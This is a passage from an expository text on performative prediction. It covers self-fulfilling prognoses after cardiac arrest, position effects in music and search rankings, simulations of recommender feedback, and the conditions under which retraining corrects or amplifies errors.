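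Retraining can undo the benefit. In the heart attack example, the newest data show a 15% risk in the group that received the drug. A model retrained on these data predicts a risk below the 20% cutoff for everyone, so doctors stop prescribing the drug and the group's rate returns to 40%. After the next retraining, the model predicts a high risk for the group again and doctors resume prescribing. If the hospital retrained only on its latest data each time, it would alternate between 25 and 50 heart attacks a round, even though the patients and the drug stayed the same.

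### Why good calibration can be a bad sign

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is more informative here. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, and 20% survived. In the heart attack example, the model predicted a 40% risk, and the observed rate was 15%. In each case, the change in treatment caused the gap between the predicted and observed rates.

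van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a model is calibrated on past data, each group's prediction matches its outcome rate under the old policy. If the model is still calibrated once doctors use it, the same prediction also matches the rate under the new policy. The two rates must then be equal, so for every group either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is of no use for deciding on treatment.

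A hospital that notices poor calibration will often assume that its patients have changed and retrain the model. In the radiotherapy example, retraining removes the clearest sign of harm. The new model predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors. The center keeps refusing them treatment, 20% of them survive, and the model is now perfectly calibrated. Predictions and outcomes are now stable, but in every 200 patients, 20 die who would have lived six months under the original policy. Comparing calibration before and after the retrained model's deployment shows only that replacing the first model with the second changed nothing.

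According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European regulators have recommended monitoring medical AI after its release, but mainly for predictive performance. This focus could lead a hospital to keep the radiotherapy model, whose AUC rose, and withdraw the heart attack model, whose AUC fell.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. In the ECMO scenario, this would keep the deaths of excluded patients from lowering the estimate to zero. But the hospital would still have no recent transplant patients who received ECMO, so the estimate would stay near 9%, below the cutoff, even if the treatment had improved.

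### Withdrawing life support after a poor prognosis

The best evidence that medical predictions bring about their own outcomes concerns doctors' judgments rather than algorithms. Patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest often remain in a coma, and doctors try to predict whether the brain will recover. If the outlook seems poor, doctors and family may agree to withdraw life support, and the patient almost always dies.

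Mertens imagines two patients, Avery and Blake, who both receive a poor prognosis and die after doctors withdraw life support. Avery would have died anyway, so the prediction was only operative, meaning that it changed how the death came about. Blake would have survived without severe disability, so the prediction was transformative. The two medical records look the same despite the enormous moral difference between the cases.

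A doctor who gives a drug to someone with an unknown allergy will see the reaction and learn from it. Blake's doctor sees the predicted death, so doesn't learn that the test was wrong and may become more confident in it. Avery's doctor was right but can't know that either. Mertens describes one exception, in which a patient unexpectedly goes on breathing after doctors remove the ventilator. The patient's survival reveals the mistake, but only because removing the ventilator did not cause the expected death.

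Withdrawing treatment may still be the right decision. Families also consider what the patient would have wanted, how bad a survivor's disabilities might be, and the burden of further treatment. But the prognosis they rely on is hard to check because it can be self-fulfilling.

#### What happened to similar patients

Golan, Herren and colleagues note in *Association of early withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy for perceived neurological prognosis* that guidelines advise against withdrawing life support in the first 72 hours because of an expected poor brain outcome, but that doctors commonly do so. *Prevalence, reasons, and timing of decisions to withhold/withdraw life-sustaining therapy* examined 510 decisions to limit treatment for patients resuscitated with ECMO. The median decision came on day 2, and decisions were most common on day 1. Doctors cited an unfavorable outlook for the brain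 in 59% of cases.

Some patients wake up later than that. *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management* identified a group of late awakeners who made up about 13% of all patients and a third of those with good outcomes. They were in a deep coma for the first 48 hours, and a bedside examination could not distinguish them from people with irreversible brain damage. *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors* found that about one in ten patients still in a coma at 72 hours eventually recovered. Sedatives that were slow to clear probably caused part of the delay.

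Researchers can estimate how many deaths early withdrawal causes by comparing patients whose life support ended early with similar patients who stayed on it. May, Ruthazer and colleagues (2019) did this with data from several centers in *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common*. Everyone in the early-withdrawal group died, while 21% of the matched patients had a good outcome. A statistical model predicted that 19% of the early-withdrawal group would have done well with continued support.

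If that estimate is right, nearly one in five of those withdrawals was transformative. But a comparison like this can adjust only for what is in the records. Doctors may have noticed signs of severe damage that were not recorded, and families may have chosen withdrawal more often for people who were already frail. Either would make the patients who died look more likely to recover than they were.

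#### What experts thought would have happened

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) instead asked specialists to judge individual cases. They studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest and reached one US center between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left the hospital alive. Another 340 had a clearly poor outcome, either brain death or discharge without regaining consciousness.

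The remaining 1,431 died in circumstances that left their potential for recovery uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn support from 867 of them because they expected a poor brain outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them in this group because doctors might have held back some treatments.

Groups of three or four experts, drawn from an international panel of 38, reviewed every uncertain case. Each expert separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive if life support had continued. In 36% of cases, all the experts put it below 1%. In 16%, all of them put it at 1% or more, and in the remaining 48% they disagreed about whether it was below 1%.

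At least one expert saw a 1% or greater chance of recovery in 64% of cases, or 913 patients. The median estimate was below 1%, and in 86% of cases every expert put the chance below 10%. If all 913 patients had had exactly a 1% chance, about nine would have survived, so the 64% figure does not mean that most of these patients would have recovered. The stronger finding is the experts' disagreement, which suggests that specialists lack a reliable common standard for recognizing a hopeless case.

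The experts' estimates may also be biased. Without knowing the outcome, they reviewed 30 patients who had recovered and never put the chance of recovery below the "25% to 50%" category. No similar test was possible for patients who had died after withdrawal. The experts knew these patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. They had also trained in hospitals where a poor prognosis often leads to withdrawal, so the same feedback loop had shaped their judgment.

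The share of patients at this center with a good outcome also depends heavily on how researchers treat the 1,431 uncertain cases. It is 26% if they count all of these as poor outcomes, as most studies do, 65% if they leave them out, and 86% if they count them all as good. The last figure is far too optimistic, but it is the highest rate consistent with the recorded outcomes alone. Anyone training a prognostic model on these patients would have to make the same choice, and the usual choice would train the model as if every withdrawal had been correct.

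#### Patients who stayed on life support

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest. The study excluded anyone whose doctors withdrew life support in the first four weeks, so a test that predicted a poor outcome could not bring it about that way during this period. A year later, 33 patients had a good outcome and 68 had died or had severe disabilities.

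Single tests in the first week sometimes gave seriously misleading results. Among patients who later did well, 5 of the 29 whose reflexes were tested had no pupil or corneal reflexes, and 2 of the 19 who had an EEG showed a pattern that doctors regard as a very bad sign. Of the 15 patients with at least two bad results in the first week, one recovered. By the end of the second week, after doctors had repeated many of the tests, 16 patients had at least two bad results, and none of them recovered.

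Sixteen patients are too few to establish that recovery is impossible. Even with no recoveries, a standard 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate extends to 21%. However, Goetze and colleagues cite larger studies from South Korea and Italy that limited or avoided withdrawal of life support, and in these too, no recommended pair of bad results gave a wrong prediction. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* adds some support from a hospital that usually observed patients for at least seven days. Some patients there stayed on life support despite poor test results, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recovery among them.

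This evidence is compatible with the 19% estimate from May and colleagues because the two concern different decisions. A prognosis made in the first days rests on fewer tests, sedatives may still distort the results, and patients who will wake late have not yet done so. A prognosis based on several bad results in the second week is much less likely to be wrong. Transformative self-fulfillment is therefore probably far more common after early withdrawals. This matters in practice because many withdrawals happen before the second week. At the center that Elmer and colleagues studied, the median time from arrest to withdrawal for a poor brain prognosis was 76 hours.

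Goetze and colleagues also examined 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew support early. These patients resembled the others on admission, but their later test results were at least as bad as those of patients who stayed on support and did poorly. A model fitted to the 101 patients gave 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. These results make it less likely that doctors withdrew support from many people who would have recovered.

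This comparison is limited because the excluded patients were often in worse condition than those who stayed on support. Of the excluded patients, 48% lacked a normal brain response to stimulation of a nerve in the arm. Among the patients who stayed on support and took this test in the first two weeks, only three lacked it. All three did poorly, but three people are too few to show what would have happened to the excluded patients had they stayed on support. Doctors remove from the data the patients they are most pessimistic about, so the more consistently they follow a test, the less evidence remains about whether it is right.

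Data from countries where doctors rarely withdraw life support can fill only part of this gap. Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors there may still treat a patient less intensively once they expect a poor outcome. In the German study too, the treating doctors and families knew the test results, and the researchers had excluded only withdrawals in the first four weeks. A prediction can shorten a patient's life through many smaller decisions, such as not starting dialysis, and a study that records only whether doctors withdrew support would miss them.

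## Rankings that create the popularity they predict

A ranking changes how many people notice the songs, videos or web pages in it, but not the items themselves. People look at the top of a list first, so the items that a recommender system ranks highest get clicks partly because of their position. The system may then treat those clicks as a sign of what people like.

### Two songs of equal appeal

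A simple model splits the chance of a click into two factors:

chance of a click = examination × relevance.

Examination is the chance that a person notices the item, and in this model it depends only on the item's position. Relevance is the chance that someone who notices the item clicks on it.

Suppose a site lists two songs, A and B, and 20% of the people who notice either song click on it. Every visitor notices the song in first place, and half of them notice the one in second. The site has no data yet, so it puts A first at random. Of the first 1,000 visitors, 200 click on A and 100 on B. The site therefore rates A as twice as popular and leaves it on top. After 10,000 visitors, A leads by 2,000 clicks to 1,000. The site's forecasts are accurate, because 10% of visitors do click on B as long as it stays in second place.

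The same process can hold back a better song. Suppose B's relevance is 30% and A's is still 20%.

| Order | Clicks on A per 1,000 visitors | Clicks on B per 1,000 visitors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| B first | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Whichever song starts on top gets more clicks and stays there, so both orders are stable. With A first, the site gets 50 fewer clicks per 1,000 visitors than it would with B first, but it has no record of the other order to compare with. To overtake A from second place, B would need a relevance above 40%, more than twice A's. In general, a better item stays in the lower place if its advantage in relevance is smaller than the higher place's advantage in examination.

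### A music market with eight histories

On a real site, nobody can tell how popular a song would have become if it had started lower in the ranking. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running the same market several times. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

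Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, in random order. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. In each experiment, the researchers randomly divided this group into eight "worlds" of about 700 people. Every world started with zero downloads, and its members saw only their own world's counts.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order even when the counts were visible. In the second, the most downloaded songs came first. Sorting by downloads is about the simplest predictive ranking, since it amounts to a guess that the next visitor will want what earlier visitors wanted. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives figures for both experiments.

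| | Counts shown, random order | Counts shown, most downloaded first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing the top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a mid-ranked song | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality of downloads (Gini coefficient) | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song gets them all. Downloads were more unequal in every world in the second experiment than in any world in the first. The coefficient was only 0.19 among people in the second experiment who saw no download counts.

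Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's appeal by its share of downloads among people who saw no counts. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but songs in between could rank almost anywhere. The average gap between a song's market shares in two worlds was about 50% larger when the site sorted the songs, but this increase was not quite statistically significant.

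Popularity seems to have mainly affected which songs people played. In the second experiment, 40% of plays led to a download when people could see the counts, compared with 38% when they couldn't. The gap in plays was much larger, with the top song played ten times as often as a mid-ranked one. The download averages mix songs of different appeal, so a high count could also have made a song sound better. But they fit the model's distinction between noticing an item and liking it. In their *Supporting Online Material* (2006), Salganik and colleagues report that the median participant played only one song, so a good song far down the list had little chance of being heard.

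Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older participants and the songs again sorted by downloads. Those who saw the counts played 7.2 songs each on average, about twice as many as in the second experiment. Downloads were about as unequal as before, but the two worlds seemed to differ less from each other. The researchers suspect that extra listening kept the most appealing songs from going unnoticed.

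The experiments can't show how much of the effect came from position alone. Sorting the list moved popular songs to the top but also made their counts more noticeable. The site's layout and mix of participants also changed between the first two experiments. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it.

### Turning the ranking upside down

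The download counts shown in the first three experiments were all true. Salganik and Watts tested false counts in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. They let a real ranking form, then inverted it for some later visitors, so that the least popular song appeared with the most popular song's count, and so on through the list. New downloads then added to the false counts.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order, partly because the very best songs recovered. The inversion also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. In the two-song example, the site also gets fewer clicks when the worse song is on top.

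*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a recovery can happen even if many people follow the crowd. Others choose what they think is best, and their choices give later visitors a reason to do the same.

Whether this is enough depends on how many people resist and how clear the difference in quality is. Suppose song A has far more downloads, but three quarters of those who judge for themselves prefer song B. If 60 of every 100 visitors take the leading song, B gets 30 of the next 100 downloads and never catches up. If only 30 follow the leader, B gets about 52 and eventually passes A. But if 30 follow the leader and only 60% of the others prefer B, it gets 42 and stays behind. This may be why the very best songs recovered in the inverted market when most others didn't.

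The outcome also depends on how people follow. If followers spread their choices in proportion to past downloads, rather than all taking the leader, B's share always moves toward 75%, provided that some people judge for themselves. Residents' reports had a similar effect in the urn model of policing, where even a few reports prevented a complete runaway. A list that directs most attention to its top item pushes a market toward the case where followers all take the leader and that correction is not assured.

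### How much a search ranking moves clicks

The advantage of a top position can be measured on real platforms. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) asked 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged their search results before the page appeared. For each search, the extension applied a randomly chosen arrangement, such as leaving the page unchanged, swapping two of the top three results, or hiding the advertisements. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the researchers collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

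Google's top result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24%, and two places down it got about 16%. In the simple model, this means second place gets 56% as much attention as first. A result there could be almost 1.8 times as relevant as the one above it and still get fewer clicks.

In every order Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. They conclude that all these rankings are close to being stable points, so a search engine that ranked by raw clicks alone would have little reason to change any of them. But clicks depended on relevance as well as position. Google's usual top result drew more clicks in first place than other results did there, which made Google's own order better than the alternatives.

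The participants were people the researchers knew or could reach by email, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. However, the European Commission reported a similar loss from a two-place drop in the United Kingdom when it investigated Google for favoring its own shopping service. Google showed that service in a box on the results page while rival services moved down the list. On pages that normally had such a box, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that adding the box and the advertisements and moving the top result down one place together reduced that result's clicks by 66%. The experiment ended before Google began placing AI-written summaries above many results in 2024, and those summaries may have changed these rates.

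The advantage of first place isn't always this large. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on an earlier study of search advertising, in which an advertisement got 0.0048 more clicks per display in the first slot than in the second, an increase of 21% over the second slot's average click rate. Google's top result got 79% more clicks in first place than in second. If 21% is typical for advertisements, the second advertisement would need to be only about 1.2 times as relevant as the first to overtake it.

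### Simulated users with fixed tastes

Researchers mostly use simulations to follow a feedback loop through many rounds of retraining, and the results depend on their assumptions about users. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) assume that tastes never change. Each of their 100 simulated users picks one item at a time and never picks the same item twice. Users know almost exactly how much they would like each item, but they multiply that value by *n*^(−0.8), where *n* is the item's position, so items further down the list count for less.

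This gives second place 57% of the weight of first place, and third place 42%. The measurements on Google were 56% and about 37%, so the assumption about position is realistic, at least for search.

Suppose a user would value the top item at 0.30 and the second at 0.50. After the adjustment for position, the second is worth only 0.29, so the user picks the top item. The system records a preference for the item the user likes less, and trains on that record.

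Chaney and colleagues compared simulated recommendation systems trained once with systems retrained at every step. Repeated retraining made users' choices more alike without making the recommendations more useful. Some similarity is harmless, since people with similar tastes should often get the same recommendations. But *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a software tool for such simulations, reports that the feedback in the study made behavior more uniform than it would have been if every user had received the recommendations that suited them best. The users whose choices became most uniform also tended to lose the most.

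The loop can also affect how new systems are tested. Companies often test a new recommender by checking how well it predicts past clicks. Chaney and colleagues point out that this test favors recommenders similar to the one that was running when the clicks occurred. In the two-song example, a new model that correctly put B first would do badly, because most of the past clicks went to A.

### Simulated users whose interests change

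Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, make the opposite assumption about tastes. In the basic version of their model, a user's interest in an item rises a little after each click and falls a little each time the item appears without a click. The chance of a click is

1/(1 + e^(−μ)),

where μ is the user's current interest. If μ is 0, the chance is 50% and interest is as likely to rise as to fall. Above 0, clicks are more common than non-clicks, so interest tends to keep rising. Below 0, it tends to keep falling.

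Suppose one person has a 60% chance of clicking on videos about a certain sport and another has a 40% chance. If each showing moves their interest by 0.01, the largest step in the researchers' simulation, and interest follows its average path, then after about 460 showings the first person has a 95% chance of clicking and the second a 5% chance. A system that tracked both people perfectly would have predicted accurately throughout, and its estimates would have moved to the extremes along with their interests.

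Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in an item eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started, with probability 1. Roughly, interest must always have some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. For interest to stay at an extreme, there must also be a steady average push outward when interest is high or low, and each step must be limited in size. The theorems cover an item that the system shows endlessly, so in this model the system can only change the speed of the drift, unless it stops showing the item.

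Their simulations compared several ways of choosing five items to show at each step. A system that knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the favorites caused faster drift than two standard learning methods that also explored. Random recommendations caused the slowest drift, so greater accuracy made the problem worse. Exploration could also speed up drift in some cases by helping a system discover which items users would become most attached to. The researchers propose continually adding new items, at least in proportion to the number of recommendations, so that no item has to be shown an unlimited number of times.

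The assumption that clicking makes people more interested is hard to justify in general, because people also get bored. If interest fell after a click, repeated showings would push it back toward the middle. The effect of a click probably differs between, say, a favorite musician and a news story the user has already read.

### How much users choose for themselves

Some of the narrowing that people blame on recommender systems would happen without them. A 2015 study of Facebook by Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic found that people's own choices did more than the ranking algorithm to create echo chambers. Researchers who used automated accounts to isolate the effect of YouTube's recommendations later reached a similar conclusion about how much partisan content people watch. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram have also found that ranking has only limited effects on users'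 attitudes.

These findings are a good reason to doubt that ranking alone creates people's political views. They are compatible with the large effects in search, because changing which link someone clicks is much easier than changing what they believe. A person looking for a hotel may have no strong preference between the first two results, but someone choosing political news often has a favorite source and will look for it.

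Comparing the influence of users and algorithms also becomes difficult once a feedback loop has been running for years. Such comparisons usually take the user's present tastes as given, so any effect that earlier recommendations had on those tastes is counted as the user's influence. A user who picks the most interesting of ten stories makes a real choice, but the algorithm has already used a prediction to select those ten.

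Researchers can use automated accounts to test how a system responds to behavior, since the accounts have no tastes to change. In early 2019, Joe Whittaker and colleagues had one account interact mainly with far-right material for a week. On YouTube, the account became twice as likely to be shown extreme content, while a similar test on Reddit found no significant effect. The YouTube result demonstrates that recorded clicks can change recommendations on that platform, but not whether a person would have watched or liked the recommended videos.

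### Shuffling the order

A site can separate the effect of position from that of relevance by showing some visitors the same items in a random order. Suppose the site with songs A and B, where B is better but A is listed first, shuffles the list for 20,000 of its million visitors. About 10,000 visitors then see each order.

| | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 visitors who see A first | 2,000 | 1,500 |
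| 10,000 visitors who see B first | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 4,500 |

Each song has now spent equal time in each position, so the click totals have the correct ratio of 1.5 to 1 in favor of B. Each song got half as many clicks in second place as in first, so the site can correct its ordinary records by counting every second-place click twice. This is the inverse-probability weighting that corrected the patrol records, with the chance of being noticed in place of the chance of a patrol.

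The harm from shuffling can be small. If the site had already been showing the better song first, the shuffle would have given 10,000 visitors the wrong order and lost about 500 clicks, or 0.1% of the total. Shuffling a long list completely would do much more harm, since it would bring poor results to the top. In the European Commission's investigation, an experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to poorer results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues made only small swaps for this reason, and their test users gave no sign of noticing them.

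A site may not need to shuffle items if it has already changed its ranking several times. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention researchers who used clicks recorded under different past rankings to estimate the effect of position. This works only if the same items appeared in different places for reasons unrelated to how much people wanted them at the time.

The weights are less reliable than the shuffled comparison because they assume that position has the same effect on every page. In the search experiment, the effect was larger for queries with many possible results. It also tended to be larger when a special element, such as a map or a video, separated the two swapped results. People may also trust the top result more because it is at the top, in which case position affects how relevant a result seems as well as whether people look at it. The shuffled totals would still compare the two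 songs fairly, since each spends the same time in first place, but weights calculated from one kind of page could be wrong for another.

Randomized ordering can't remove every effect of past popularity either. In the first music experiment, the songs were in random order, but visible download counts still made popularity more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. And if repeated exposure has changed what a person enjoys, shuffling will accurately measure the new taste, but not what the person would have liked without that exposure.

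## When retraining amplifies an error and when it corrects it

When a site never shuffles its list but retrains its model on the clicks it collects, an early mistake about a song could fade over many rounds or become permanent. Researchers use the theory of performative prediction to try to work out which will happen, for rankings, patrols, loans and medical predictions.

### The stable model and the best model

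In their 2020 paper, Perdomo and colleagues treat the data as something each model produces. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once people act on that model. Each retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average error on the latest D(θ).

At a stable point, no other model would have a lower error on the data that the current model produces. The performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data it would itself produce. Retraining can miss the optimal model because it fits the latest data without accounting for how a different model would change them.

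Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it comes up heads 60% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.3 points. The stable forecast is 64.3%, because the coin then comes up heads 64.3% of the time. But a forecast of 75% has the lowest average squared error, 0.225 compared with 0.230 at the stable forecast, even though the true chance of heads is then only 67.5%. The higher forecast makes heads more likely and the tosses easier to predict, which lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it.

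An organization can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking whether it is optimal is much harder, because that requires knowing what data every other model would produce. The difference between a stable model and an optimal one matters less when the model has little influence, since Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two is at most proportional to the strength of that influence.

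Both definitions concern prediction error and nothing else. The retrained radiotherapy model, for example, was stable and perfectly calibrated but still harmful.

### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the model's influence is weak enough, which they define with three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The loss is the measure of error that training minimizes, and its smoothness, β, is the most that its slope can change when the data move by one unit. Its curvature, γ, is the least rate at which the slope steepens as the parameters move away from their best values. Retraining converges from any starting model to a single stable point if sensitivity times smoothness is smaller than curvature, or

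εβ/γ < 1.

If two models' parameters differ by 1, the data they produce differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. A given change in slope moves the minimum less when the loss is more sharply curved, so after one round of retraining the parameters differ by at most εβ/γ, where γ is the minimum curvature. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce any initial difference to less than a thousandth of its size. With limited data, retraining ends up near the stable point rather than exactly at it, and the proof requires a ratio below one half.

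Retraining can fail if any part of the condition is missing. Without curvature, even very weak feedback can make retraining alternate forever between two extreme models. In another example, the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 once the prediction reaches 1/2, so retraining produces the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and no stable point exists. Predictions alternated in the same way at the hospital that prescribed a preventive drug when predicted risk exceeded 20%.

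Such jumps are common. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls these limits on a model's influence "patently false in practice", because doctors and schools often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once the ratio is slightly above 1, finding a stable point by any method, not just retraining, can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player would gain by deviating alone. Computer scientists doubt that any fast method exists for that problem. This is a worst-case result for models with many parameters, so a particular lender or website may not have trouble.

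Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting an organization choose at random among several models. In the example with the jump, a forecaster could announce 49% on half of all days and 50% on the rest. The event then happens on every 49% day and on no 50% day, so it happens half the time overall, and no fixed forecast would do noticeably better on the combined data. They prove that a stable mixture like this always exists, however the predictions affect the data, and give a method that finds one with few deployments. The number of deployments matters because, as they note, a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Still, neither 49% nor 50% is a useful probability for any particular day, so stability is a weak guarantee here.

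Data from outside the loop make ordinary retraining more stable. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026), a fixed share of the data doesn't depend on the model, which reduces the ratio by the same share. If a quarter of the data come from outside, a ratio of 1.2 becomes 0.9 and retraining converges. In the paper's simulations of credit scoring, a larger outside share brought retraining closer to the stable model when the outside population stayed the same, but left it further away when that population changed at random each round.

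### A signal that does not depend on the model

In Hardt's model, the outside influence is part of every outcome. A video site predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. The time they actually watch depends partly on this display and partly on something that has nothing to do with the model, such as the quality of the video. Hardt calls the second part the stable signal. On average,

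recorded outcome = *a* × signal + *b* × current prediction,

where *a* is the strength of the signal and *b* is the feedback strength.

The prediction that minimizes squared error for a given kind of case is the average outcome recorded for it. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, retraining therefore gives

next prediction = *a* × signal + *b* × current prediction.

A prediction that no longer changes must equal *a* × signal/(1 − *b*). If *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, the model has nine times as much weight as the signal, but the prediction still converges to the signal because 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Retraining therefore eventually removes the site's initial error. Each round multiplies the remaining error by 0.9, so 35% of it is left after ten rounds.

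The table follows a video with a signal of 10 minutes and an initial prediction of 20. In every column, *a* is 0.1.

| Retrainings | *b* = 0.9 | *b* = 1.2 | *b* = 1.2 with a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 57.2 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 149.8 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 10.4 | 5,929 | 3.4 |

At *b* = 0.9, the site needs 29 retrainings to reduce the error to less than 5% of its original size. A platform that deploys a new model every two weeks would take a little over a year. A city that retrains once a year, as Rotterdam did, would need almost three decades, and the signal would probably change during that time.

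The limit equals the signal only because *a* and *b* add up to 1. If *b* were 0.95 and *a* still 0.1, the predictions would settle at 20 minutes, and if *b* were 0.5, they would settle at 2. Both limits accurately forecast the watch times the site will record, because its display decisions help to produce them, but neither is a good measure of the video's quality. If every video has the same *a* and *b*, every prediction ends up too high or too low by the same factor, so the videos are still ranked correctly.

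At *b* = 1.2, a one-minute increase in the prediction raises the next one by 1.2 minutes, and the predictions grow without limit. No real audience would watch for 5,929 minutes, so the feedback would eventually have to weaken. The equation can't describe what happens then, but it shows that retraining won't correct the error while *b* stays above 1.

Hardt's remedy is a penalty on large predictions. The site minimizes the squared error plus δ times the squared prediction, which divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. The remaining error then shrinks by a factor of *b*/(1 + δ) each round. With *b* = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, this factor is 0.8, and the predictions converge to

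0.1 × signal/(1.5 − 1.2),

or a third of the signal. Machine learning engineers usually add such penalties to keep a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty increases the curvature in the convergence condition, and a large enough one can offset any positive feedback of this kind.

This makes the predictions wrong in a predictable way. In the example, they settle at 3.3 minutes while visitors watch for 5, and more retraining doesn't close the gap. A site that only needs to rank its videos can ignore an error that scales every prediction by the same factor, but a bank that sets interest rates from predicted defaults can't. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that additional penalties can eliminate the meaningful stable points of the original problem.

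#### When feedback is negative

If *b* is negative, a higher prediction lowers the outcome. The road that takes 40 minutes after a forecast of 20, and 20 minutes after a forecast of 40, has a feedback strength of −1. A forecaster who retrains only on the latest journey alternates between predicting 20 and 40 forever, but one who averages both journeys predicts 30, and the next journey takes 30 minutes.

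*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves more generally that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. But pooling doesn't stop growth from positive feedback. When *b* is 1.2 and a site trains on all its past rounds, its predictions still grow without limit, only more slowly, as the benefits office's did when it pooled its inspection records.

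### Rankings under strong feedback

A site that only needs a ranking can also control strong feedback by rescaling its predictions after each retraining to keep their overall size constant. This preserves the ratios between them. Hardt proves that the rescaled predictions converge to the direction of the signal, however large *b* is, as long as the feedback is positive and acts equally on all cases. The only exception is a starting model that points in exactly the opposite direction to the signal.

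Suppose videos A and B have signals of 0.6 and 0.8, but the site initially predicts 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1.2, the first retraining gives 1.02 for A and 0.80 for B. Without rescaling, A's lead grows from 0.20 to 0.22 and keeps growing with every retraining. The signal adds 0.02 in B's favor each round, which is less than the old predictions add to A's lead.

Rescaling removes that growth by dividing both new predictions by about 1.3. A's lead falls to 0.17, and the next contribution from the signal counts as much as the last one did. B overtakes A at the ninth retraining. If *b* were 12 instead, it would take about 85 retrainings. By the theorem, strong feedback doesn't prevent the correction, but the correction may come too late to be useful.

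Hardt concludes that repeated retraining will settle on quality even if clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality. This seems hard to reconcile with the policing, lending and music examples, where errors persisted or grew.

### Where the correction fails

Hardt does not work through those examples, so the following comparison is an inference from each model's assumptions, not a result from any of the papers.

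When the urn receives only the incidents officers discover, an area's new records equal its crime rate multiplied by its share of patrols. This is Hardt's equation with *a* = 0 and the crime rate as *b*. All of these records depend on the predictions, so they provide no independent signal for retraining.

Reports from residents add a stable signal. When they had the same weight as discoveries in the Oakland example, each area's new records equaled half its crime rate, plus the other half multiplied by its share of patrols. The area with more crime therefore had both a stronger signal from reports and stronger feedback from patrols, so it still got slightly too many patrols.

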